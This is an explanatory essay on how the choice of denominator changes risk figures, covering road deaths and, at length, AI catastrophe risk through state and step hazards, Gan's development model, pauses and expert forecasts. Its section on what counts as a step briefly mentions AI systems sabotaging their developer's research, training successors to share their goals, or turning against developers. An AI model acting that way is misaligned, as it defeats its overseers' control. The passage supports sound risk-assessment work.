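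Improving a road can lower its death rate per kilometre but increase the total number of deaths. Suppose an improvement cuts the rate from 6 to 4 deaths per billion kilometres, but also attracts more drivers, so traffic grows from 1 billion to 1.6 billion kilometres a year. The risk per kilometre falls by a third, but yearly deaths rise from 6 to 6.4.

Deaths per resident would correctly show that deaths had risen, because the road hardly changes the number of residents. But this measure would leave out the value of 600 million extra kilometres of travel and any deaths prevented on the roads those drivers used before. The planner has to estimate total deaths across the network with and without the improvement, then decide whether the extra travel is worth any increase. That decision depends on values, as Slovic would expect.

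### Publishing several measures

Publishing several measures lets readers pick the one that fits their decision. Planning (2017), a magazine for city planners, treats road deaths per mile as an indicator of traffic safety and deaths per resident as an indicator of public health. The total number of deaths matters most to campaigns that aim to eliminate them. There is no need to combine these figures, because they serve different purposes.

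Barnett objects to offering several measures of the same thing. The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes a range of airline safety statistics and leaves readers to form an overall impression. If some of those statistics are based on the assumption that risk grows with distance and others on the assumption that it doesn't, Barnett sees no logical way to combine them. He argues that combining flawed measures doesn't produce a sound one.

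Even a simple average of two relative risks can make either machine look worse, depending on which one is the baseline. In the earlier example, machine A causes 2 deaths per million hours and 2 per million jobs, while machine B causes 1 and 4. B's rates are 0.5 and 2 times A's, which average 1.25, so B looks 25 percent worse. But A's rates are 2 and 0.5 times B's, which also average 1.25, so A looks 25 percent worse. For someone with a fixed number of jobs to do, B causes twice as many deaths as A, and the hourly rate is irrelevant to that comparison.

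Counting how many measures favour each option is no better. In the table of two chemical plants, North and South were each worse on three of the six measures. But two of the three on which North was worse, deaths per facility and deaths per million people in the country, always rank the plants in the same order. Removing one would leave South worse on three measures and North worse on two.

Barnett's objection is a good reason not to blend measures or decide a comparison by counting how many measures favor each side. It is a weaker reason to withhold measures that serve different readers, as long as the publisher explains what each is for. Publishing the exposure data as well would let readers calculate a rate that the publisher left out.

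### Measures chosen for their result

Interested parties can influence the choice of measure, as disputes over road deaths in the United States show. In his Boston University dissertation, *Normalizing accidents*, Vardi (2012) studied how public discussion shaped traffic accidents as a social problem. Streetsblog's *How America's Staggering Traffic Death Rate Became Matter-of-Fact* (2015) describes his later research on the subject.

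In the early 1920s, newspapers reported individual tragedies and yearly totals, such as the nearly 15,000 deaths that the Los Angeles Times blamed on cars in 1922. Car industry publications preferred deaths per mile, which emphasised improvements in safety and drew attention away from the growth of driving. In 1924, a national conference on road safety adopted deaths per vehicle, the measure that the car makers' trade association preferred. This rate falls whenever the number of cars grows faster than the number of deaths.

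According to Vardi, federal safety agencies later adopted deaths per mile partly because it helped show that their programmes were working. In one update, an agency called 1992, when 39,250 people died in traffic crashes, the best year ever by that measure.

Deaths per resident changed little over those seventy years. There were roughly 14 road deaths per 100,000 people in 1922, when the population was about 110 million, and 15 in 1992, when it was about 255 million. Driving had become far safer per mile, but Americans drove so much more that their yearly risk of dying on the road was about the same.

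The agency's claim about 1992 may not have been meant to mislead. Total deaths had also fallen, from 46,386 in 1987, so either measure would have shown a recent improvement. An organization with a stake in the result can also prefer a measure that is right for some purposes. Deaths per mile suits a driver choosing between two routes of the same length, but not a government deciding how much driving to encourage.

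Drivers' groups complain about selective use of measures too. The National Motorists Association's *Crash Data* argues that rates per mile are more accurate than the totals the media usually quote, because someone who drives 50,000 miles a year has ten times the exposure of someone who drives 5,000. The distance is ten times greater, but the risk is less than ten times greater if people who drive less have more accidents per mile.

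One sign that someone chose a measure for its result is that they drop it when the result changes. Suppose a recession cuts driving by 8 percent and total road deaths by 5 percent. Deaths per mile then rise by about 3 percent. An agency that reports deaths per mile while traffic is growing and switches to total deaths in a recession is probably choosing whichever looks better.

Researchers can make such switches easier to spot by ranking their measures before they see the results. *Evidence Over Ideology* (2026), a study of traffic restrictions and 20 mph speed limits in London, uses the number of collisions that kill or seriously injure someone as its first measure and the total number of injury collisions as its second. The share of collisions that are fatal or serious is only a secondary measure, because it describes the mix of reported collisions rather than anyone's risk.

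Suppose that a speed limit reduces all injury collisions from 100 to 55 and fatal or serious ones from 20 to 15. An opponent could truthfully report that the share of collisions that were fatal or serious had risen from 20 to 27 percent, although their number had fallen by a quarter.

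## AI catastrophe risk per month and per new model

Barnett rejected deaths per kilometre as a measure of airline safety because most of a flight's danger comes from takeoff and landing rather than cruising. A similar question for AI catastrophe is whether the danger builds up month by month or comes with each more capable model. Accident records can't settle this because no such catastrophe has happened, but the answer affects whether developing AI more slowly would be safer.

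### State risk and step risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition and grows with the time spent there, while a step risk comes from making a transition, however long it takes. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, gives asteroid strikes and nuclear war as examples of state risks, and the creation of the first superintelligent AI as a step risk.

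A model in use could fail on any day, so it makes sense to measure that risk per unit of time. Training a stronger model is dangerous because nobody yet knows how it will behave, so it makes more sense to measure that risk per model trained or per gain in capability. A company that trains three stronger models takes this second risk three times, whether the work lasts one year or two.

Delaying a new model can also make it safer. McAleese guesses that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research on AI alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Waiting also leaves humanity exposed to other dangers that such an AI might remove. Natural hazards such as asteroids add only about 0.0001 percent a year, too little to justify hurrying.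 On these very uncertain figures, hurrying would make sense only if the other dangers together added more than about 1 percent a year.

### Gan's model

The economist Li Gan combines both kinds of risk in a model of AI development. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, where it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. At capability F, the hazard rate per month is

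[h(F) + k(F) × (capability gained per month)] × e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the state hazard, which comes from running a model of capability F for a month, and k(F) is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves both hazards.

To find the total hazard, H, Gan adds up the hazard rate over the whole period. Without safety knowledge, this gives

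H = (state hazard per month, added up over time) + (step hazard per unit of capability, added up over the capability gained).

The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), as for other hazards that act continuously. Here H is the sum of the state hazard, which accumulates each month, and the step hazard, which each new model adds. Slower development adds months of state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged. During a pause, the state hazard keeps accumulating but the step hazard does not.

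Gan's main scenario has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe over 18 months of full-speed development, which makes H about 1.39. The 75 percent and the 18 months come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that offered them "for the sake of example". Gan assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally, and describes the scenario's numbers as judgments, not estimates. Gan also cites much lower judgments from a group of forecasters, who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and from surveys of AI researchers, with medians of 5 to 10 percent. The 75 percent leaves out any danger after the 18 months, because the scenario assumes that the danger ends when AI reaches the top of the scale.

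The total hazard of 1.39 over 18 months averages 0.077 a month, but few months are close to that average. The rate rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20, about 250 times as high, and three quarters of the total hazard comes in the last three months. A hazard rate can be above 1 because it is not a probability. A constant rate of 1.20 a month would mean a 70 percent chance of catastrophe within a month.

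The hazard per unit of capability rises only ninefold. The monthly rate rises about 250-fold because capability also grows 28 times as fast at the end as at the start (9 × 28 ≈ 250).

### A fast path and a slow path

A simpler example shows how the two denominators can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the state hazard is always 0.005 a month, and a developer trains five new models with a step hazard of 0.04 each, or 0.2 in total. The developer can take 18 or 36 months to do this, and learns nothing about safety in that time.

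| | 18 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| State hazard | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Step hazard | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total hazard | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 25% | 32% |
| Total hazard per month | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Total hazard per new model | 0.058 | 0.076 |

The slower path looks about a third safer per month, but it is more likely to end in catastrophe. Risk per new model ranks the two paths the same way as total risk because both produce five models.

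If T is the number of months, the average monthly hazard is 0.005 + 0.2/T, which falls as T grows, while the total hazard is 0.005T + 0.2, which rises. A developer could therefore meet a limit on average monthly risk by slowing down, even if this increases the total hazard. To bring the average down to 0.01 a month, close to the AI Futures Project's proposed cap of 1 percent per company per month, the developer would have to take 40 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be 33 percent.

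A monthly figure also doesn't show how slowing development would change the risk. If the fast path's hazard of 0.016 a month is all state hazard, taking twice as long raises the probability of catastrophe from 25 to 44 percent, but if it is all step hazard, the probability stays at 25 percent.

The same reversal occurs in Gan's scenario if safety research achieves nothing. Gan considers a rule that cuts capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of a lab's computing power, which lengthens the 18 months to 30. The probability of catastrophe rises from 75 to about 80 percent, while the average hazard falls from 0.077 to 0.054 per month.

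The effect of extra time also depends on when it comes. A 12-month pause at the very start would lower the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety research were useless. The first model has a low state hazard, so waiting adds only 0.03 to the total hazard. The lab's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the lab then passes more quickly through the later, more dangerous levels of capability, which subtracts 0.20. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the model in use by then is much more dangerous.

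### Safety research during the extra time

The slow path can be safer if the developer uses the extra time for safety research. In the example with five models, the two paths have the same total hazard if this research reduces the slow path's hazards by an average of 24 percent. If it halves them, the slow path has a 17 percent chance of catastrophe and is safer by every measure in the table.

In Gan's scenario, each month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. A 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at that level and computing power held constant, would add 0.018 to the total hazard but cut the hazard of the following 18 months from 1.39 to 0.49. The probability of catastrophe would then be 40 percent. Gan chose the 8.3 percent to produce that probability, so the result isn't evidence that a pause would work this well. The 40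 percent is another of the AI Futures Project's illustrative judgments, for a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits it.

Gan uses the fitted value to compare other policies. The probability of catastrophe is 15 percent if the lab begins with a 12-month pause, gives its capability researchers' computing power to safety research during the pause, and then develops AI at the original pace. It falls to 2 percent if the lab spends the first year entirely on safety research and, for the next 18 months, gives safety all the computing power that development doesn't need. Customers would get no service for those two and a half years. If safety research were only 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the risk under this second policy would be 8 percent.

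Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies the model to three competing labs. If they race, they finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common limit on capability research, chosen to serve their joint interests, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1 percent.

Safety can also improve without any delay. In Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a lab shifts computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on. Every level of capability arrives on its original date, but the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. If the original probability is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.

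| Policy in Gan's scenario | Months | Probability of catastrophe | Average hazard per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 18 | 75% | 0.077 |
| Slower development, useless safety research | 30 | 80% | 0.054 |
| Safety research at customers' expense | 18 | 51% | 0.040 |
| Year's pause with extra safety research | 30 | 15% | 0.005 |
| Common limit on three labs | 69 | 4.1% | 0.0006 |

Every alternative to full speed looks safer per month, including the one that makes a catastrophe more likely.

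The results depend heavily on how much protection safety research provides, which nobody has measured. They also depend on when the research happens. Gan calculates the value of a short pause as

(safety knowledge gained per month) × (hazard still ahead) − (state hazard per month of waiting).

At the start of the 18 months, each month of pause removes about 0.117 from the total hazard (0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002). The value turns negative at month 15.9, because by then the current model is dangerous to keep running and there is less future hazard for new knowledge to reduce.

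A later pause can be better than an early one. If safety research triples in productivity as models improve, and half of the early knowledge stops being useful for later models, the best time to start a 12-month pause is month 9.2.

### Technological growth and existential risk

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) apply the distinction to technology in general. They ask whether faster technological progress makes human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, more likely.

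With state risk, the hazard rate depends on the current level of technology. Faster progress reduces the time spent at each level, so it lowers the total risk if technology eventually becomes safe enough for long-term survival to be possible. If progress stopped for good, the hazard rate would stay above zero forever, so a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

In one of their illustrations, the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe forever is about 65 percent. A sudden jump to the technology of ten years later raises the hazard rate to about 0.12 percent, but it also raises the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because civilisation skips ten years of exposure. Anyone looking only at the risk per year would think the jump had made the world more dangerous.

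With step risk, the effect of speed on total risk depends on how the hazard rate changes with speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the rate proportional to speed raised to the power ζ (zeta). Going twice as fast multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time exposed to it, so total risk is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference. If ζ is 2, going twice as fast doubles total risk, and if ζ is 0.5, it cuts total risk by about 30 percent.

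Gan's model and the example with five models both assume that ζ is 1. If ζ were 2, the slow path's step hazard in that example would be 0.1 instead of 0.2. Its total would be 0.28, slightly below the fast path's 0.29, even without any safety research. This could happen if, for instance, people checked each new model less carefully when several arrived in quick succession.

A newer version of the paper considers both kinds of risk together. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that a ζ above 1 can limit the safest rate of growth, but that this rate stays above zero if there is any state risk. In the abstract of their 2025 version, they add that the safest rate "may easily be high".

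Halting growth would not remove nuclear weapons or AI models that people already use. A commenter on *Existential risk and economic growth*, a forum post about an early draft, objected that the hazard rate should drop to nearly zero if growth halted for 1,000 years, because nobody would be inventing dangerous technologies. That is correct for step risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that a complete halt is safest if all risk comes from new developments. In the five-model example, stopping permanently after the first model would avoid a step hazard of 0.16. If completing the fast path would have ended the danger, the remaining state hazard of 0.005 a month would add up to 0.16 and cancel that gain 32 months after the fast path would have ended.

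The main disagreement about delay is over where safety comes from. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that richer societies will give up more consumption to protect themselves, so growth can first raise the hazard rate and then lower it. If so, slowing growth postpones safety. In Gan's model, safety knowledge comes from research that takes time, so slower development lets it build up before the most dangerous models arrive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this possibility with an example in which protective measures improve on a fixed schedule and speeding up other technology reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero.

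Their main result also assumes that all technologies speed up together. It doesn't show that speeding up AI alone would be safer, since AI could then outpace the technologies that protect people from it.

### What counts as a step

The number of models a company releases is a poor measure of how many steps it takes. If a company trains five increasingly capable models, each with a step hazard of 0.04, but releases only the last, its step hazard is 0.2 per release and 0.04 per model trained. Another company could divide one large advance into ten small releases and cut its risk per release by 90 percent without making anything safer. Gan avoids this problem by measuring step hazard per unit of capability.

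A model can also be dangerous before its release. The AI Futures Project worries that AI systems used inside a company could sabotage the company's research or train the next model to share their goals. The project's proposed pause therefore covers internal models too. If a company uses a model internally for six months and then sells access to it for twelve, a third of the time at risk comes before the release, and a calculation that starts on the release date leaves it out.

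However, capability has no natural unit. Suppose a model's capability score doubles from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 4, and each doubling has a step hazard of 0.01. The two steps are equally dangerous per doubling, but the second looks half as dangerous per point because it covers two points instead of one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's equations allow either definition of a step. The choice doesn't affect the total hazard of going from 1 to 4, but it can change whether progress seems to be getting safer.

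It can also be hard to tell which kind of risk a failure belongs to. If a model has some chance of malfunctioning on each day of use, that is a state risk. But if training produces a model that is certain to turn against its developers at the first good opportunity, most of the risk comes from the step of training it, even if the catastrophe happens a year later. A year without a catastrophe would be some evidence that training had not produced such a model, but it would not lower a daily chance of malfunction. The drug example had the same ambiguity, since the harm could depend on luck at each dose or on a gene.

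Finally, the total risk depends on whose models it includes. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a leading country that limits its own monthly risk while a rival keeps racing. The limit lowers the probability that the leader's AI causes a catastrophe. But it raises the probability of a catastrophe worldwide, because it slows the leader late in development, and the rival can then catch up when AI is already very capable.

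## AI forecasts stated per decade, per century or without a date

Gan's probabilities cover periods of 18 to 69 months. The best-known estimates of the danger from AI mostly cover a decade or a century, and many have no stated period. Definitions of catastrophe also vary, so two people who both say 10 percent may disagree considerably.

### The estimates as worded

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. He was backing Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned, warning that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". The headline *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's name and date. Moving the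 deadline from 2036 to the end of 2030 at the same probability would more than double the average risk per year.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 6 from all causes. His figures for other threats include 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) lists the figures for these three threats as probabilities of extinction, but Ord also counts disasters that leave survivors with no prospect of recovery.

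In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts.

Other prominent estimates have no date. Axios puts the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI at 10 to 20 percent, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts it at 50 percent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as predicting a 10 to 25 percent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". In 2025 Amodei told Axios there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really,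 really badly", and neither statement mentions extinction.

In a sceptical essay, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) mentions two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent, with no period stated. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who thought this condition had an even chance of holding, and who put the risk at 10 percent otherwise, would estimate the overall risk at 40 percent.

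Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that a percentage implies expertise, although no field has a track record of predicting extinction from AI. These percentages are judgements, not measured frequencies. Stating a time period doesn't make them more accurate, but it makes clear what the forecaster is predicting.

### Converting between years, decades and centuries

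If the hazard rate is constant, the earlier formulas for repeated risks combine into one that converts a probability P over n years to a probability over m years:

1 − (1 − P)^(m/n).

Hubinger's 10 percent per decade converts to 1.05 percent per year (1 − 0.9^(1/10)) and 65 percent per century (1 − 0.9^10). The table uses the same formula for the other dated estimates, with 78 years counted from the tournament to 2100.

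| Estimate | Outcome | As stated | Per year | Per decade | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Extinction from AI | Over 10% in a decade | 1.05% | 10% | 65% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe, all causes | 1 in 6 in a century | 0.18% | 1.8% | 17% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from AI | 1 in 10 in a century | 0.11% | 1.05% | 10% |
| Tournament's AI experts | Extinction from AI | 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
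| Superforecasters | Extinction from AI | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

Ord's 1 in 6 is larger than Hubinger's 10 percent, but if the hazard is constant over time, Hubinger's estimate implies a yearly risk nearly six times as high. Hubinger's estimate also covers a narrower outcome, since it excludes causes other than AI and catastrophes that people survive.

The formula cannot convert an estimate that has no time period. Under a constant risk, the probability of the event approaches certainty over time, so an undated estimate of 20 percent makes sense only if the risk eventually fades. The hazard rate added up over all future time would then be −ln(0.8), or about 0.22, but that total could all fall within the next five years or be spread over centuries.

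In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff separates the risk that an invention causes a catastrophe within 10 years, within 50 years, or ever. The last measure suits a step risk, and it must be at least as high as the 50-year risk. Freitas-Groff uses past events, such as the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans, to get starting estimates of the risk of extinction by 2070, which range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

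### If most of the danger falls in a few years

Hubinger thinks the risk from current models is low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026). He therefore probably doesn't believe that humanity faces a 1.05 percent risk this year. If the risk were zero for the first eight years of the decade and equal in the last two, it would be 5.1 percent in each of those two, and the 1.05 percent average would be wrong for every year.

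The conversion to a century could be even further off. If the danger ended after ten years, perhaps because people had learned to control AI, the risk over the century would be 10 percent, the same as over the decade, instead of 65 percent. Hubinger and Ord may therefore disagree about AI by a factor of ten or hardly at all, depending on when each expects the danger to come.

The tournament's superforecasters expected nearly all of the danger to come after 2030. Their estimate of 0.38 percent by 2100 would imply about 0.04 percent by 2030 if the hazard were constant, but their estimate for 2030 was 0.0001 percent, about 390 times lower. They made these forecasts before the release of ChatGPT, and many of them would probably expect the danger sooner now.

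The timing of the risk also affects how much a few safe years should lower the estimate. If the hazard is constant, someone who gave 10 percent for the decade should put the remaining risk at 5.1 percent after five years without a catastrophe. If all the danger is in the last two years, the remaining risk is still 10 percent.

### Expert surveys with and without a time limit

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about the risk of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Different respondents received different versions of the question.

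| Cause and period | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The time limit made no difference to the median, and the small difference in the means could be due to chance. The researchers may have expected nearly all the danger to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the period, as people did in the flood insurance experiments.

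The answers about loss of control suggest that respondents may not have read the wording closely. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave higher estimates than those asked about extinction from AI in general, by a margin that chance would not often produce.

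The organisers repeated the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. They thought that if business continued as usual, 18 of the risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. The study's examples of a catastrophe are more than a million deaths (about 0.01 percent of humanity) or a loss of more than $100 billion, so this forecast is not necessarily worse than Hubinger's estimate, even though the period is half as long and there are 18 such risks.

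In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 percent for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who choose this work are likely to give higher estimates than other experts, so the result doesn't show that researchers in general have become more worried since 2023.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people the undated question at a Harvard talk about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. These figures are not comparable with the researchers' 5 percent, because the audience had chosen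 to attend and the added assumption may also have raised their answers.

Language models give much more uniform answers than human researchers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the undated question to 241 models. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the researchers. About 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned sources such as surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models are probably echoing their training data, in which case their agreement adds little to the human estimates.

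### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. It first asked for percentages, then in a follow-up asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X".

| Median estimate | As a percentage | As odds, with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

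Besides changing the format, the follow-up gave people ten examples of events with known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). These examples may have drawn people towards very small numbers. Asking for a percentage may have drawn them towards larger ones, because people rarely use percentages far below 1. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask some people for percentages after showing them the examples and others for odds without any examples.

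Neither set of answers is clearly more accurate. McAleese's figure of 0.0001 percent a year for natural hazards alone implies about a 1 in 13,000 chance of extinction by 2100. The graduates' figure of 1 in 15 million for all causes is over 1,000 times lower. On the other hand, someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might answer 1 percent because it seems like a small number.

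Experts might be less easily swayed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests that the researchers' quantitative training may have partly protected them, and notes that those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. But even a much weaker effect could matter. If odds and examples lowered the tournament experts' 3 percent by a factor of only 1,000, it would become about 1 in 33,000. The size of the effect among graduates surprised the institute's staff, who began a project on forecasting low probabilities, but nobody seems to have published the same comparison for AI experts.

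### Russell's comparison with nuclear power

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, compares estimates like these with the risks people accept from other technologies. Whitworth interviewed him in December 2025 for *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. Russell reasons that if a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year is acceptable, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

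The interview mentions estimates of 10 to 25 percent from the heads of AI companies, all without a time period. Russell's limit is 1 in 100 million per year, so how far the estimates exceed it depends on how many years they cover. The table shows how many times they exceed it if the hazard is constant.

| Period covered by the estimate | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 million | 25 million |
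| 10 years | 1.05 million | 2.8 million |
| 100 years | 105,000 | 287,000 |
| 1,000 years | 10,500 | 29,000 |

Russell's range matches an estimate of 10 percent spread over a period of between a decade and a century. It also matches the results of comparing 10 percent per century with each of his two limits, because the stricter limit makes every number in the table ten times as large. The interview does not include his calculation.

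He gave a bigger gap at a conference in Munich in January 2026. According to Koch in *Germansplaining*, he compared an acceptable risk of 1 in 100 million with the chief executives' 1 in 10 and said that we are off by a factor of 10 million. That factor is correct only if the whole 10 percent applies to a single year. It could be roughly right for the most dangerous year if the risk is concentrated, but it is about ten times too high as an average over a decade.

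Russell's broader point, that the estimates are far above the limit, holds for any plausible period. A 10 percent risk would have to be spread over about 10.5 million years to average 1 in 100 million a year. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent by 2100 averages about 4,900 times that limit. However, the graduates' estimate in odds, 1 in 30 million by 2100, averages about 1 in 2.3 billion a year, which would satisfy even Russell's stricter limit. The same group's percentage estimate, 2 percent, averages about 26,000 times the looser limit.

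The limit is also open to dispute. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes Russell's pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's Sam Altman, in which he said that the risk from AI should be comparable to or lower than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards. McAleese's figure for natural hazards is 1 in a million a year, 100 times Russell's limit. By that standard, a 10 percent risk per decade would be about 10,000 times too high rather than a million times.

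*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues for a much stricter limit, far below 1 in a quadrillion (10^15) per year. It starts from a British policy on nuclear waste that allows at most a 1 in a million chance per year of killing about five people. A 1 in a quadrillion chance of killing five billion people has the same expected number of deaths, and the paper argues that killing everyone should be even less acceptable. By that standard, 10 percent per decade is at least ten trillion times too high. The choice of limit can therefore affect how bad a forecast looks far more than the choice between a decade and a century.

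### If later centuries are just as dangerous

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that making this century safer is worth much less than it seems if later centuries stay dangerous, because surviving one century does not protect humanity from the next.

If the probability of extinction is r in every century, humanity will survive for another (1 − r)/r centuries on average. With a risk of 1 in 6, that is five centuries. If people eliminate the risk for this century only, humanity is certain to survive this century and can then expect five more, so the average rises from five to six. The chance of surviving ten centuries rises only from 16 to 19 percent.

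In this model, eliminating this century's risk adds one century to the average length of the future, whatever the value of r. If the risk is 1 in 2 per century, the average rises from one century to two, and if it is 1 in 100, from 99 to 100. A higher estimate of the risk doesn't make it more valuable to eliminate this century's share, because it also means a shorter future to protect.

The main reply is that the danger may be temporary. Ord thinks humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, which will end either in catastrophe or in much greater safety. If the risk is 1 in 6 this century but only 1 in 10,000 in each later century, humanity would survive about 8,300 more centuries on average. Eliminating this century's risk raises that average to 10,000, a gain of about 1,700 centuries, compared with one century if the risk were the same in every century.

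Thorstad doubts that there is enough evidence for such a large and lasting fall in risk. Eliminating a 1 in 6 risk would gain at least 1,000 centuries only if the risk in each later century were below about 1 in 6,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument that richer societies spend more on safety is one reason to expect a fall, but it doesn't establish that the risk would get that low.

Anyone who gives an undated estimate well below 100 percent for AI is assuming that the danger from AI will fade. But new technologies could bring other dangers, which advanced AI might help to remove or might make worse.

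Thorstad's argument is about the value of protecting humanity's long-term future. It gives people alive today no reason to worry less about a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade, because the danger to them is the same however safe the 22nd century turns out to be.

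## Risk limits for AI developers and the units they use

Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million per year is one person's suggestion, but regulators in other industries already set numerical limits. Proposals for AI often take aviation and nuclear power as models, although those two industries use different denominators.

### Aviation and nuclear limits

In the United States, a fault that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite this limit in discussing how much risk AI developers should accept. Suppose that airlines make 32.1 million flights a year, lasting 2.2 hours on average. The limit then allows

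32,100,000 × 2.2 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.07 events a year,

or about one every 14 years.

But the limit applies to each type of fault separately. If planes had 100 possible faults of this kind, each at the limit, airlines could expect seven such events a year.

US rules for rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The old limits added up to 90 in a million, so the new one is only slightly more lenient, though it looks about three times as lenient when compared with any one of them.

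For nuclear power in the UK, Koessler and colleagues give two limits on the risk of death to a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A company whose risk falls between the two must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Many industries use a pair of limits like this.

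A limit per plant-year allows more total risk to people who live near several plants. If each of four neighbouring plants carried a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, a resident would face about 4 in 10,000. A yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 per resident would apply to the four plants' combined risk.

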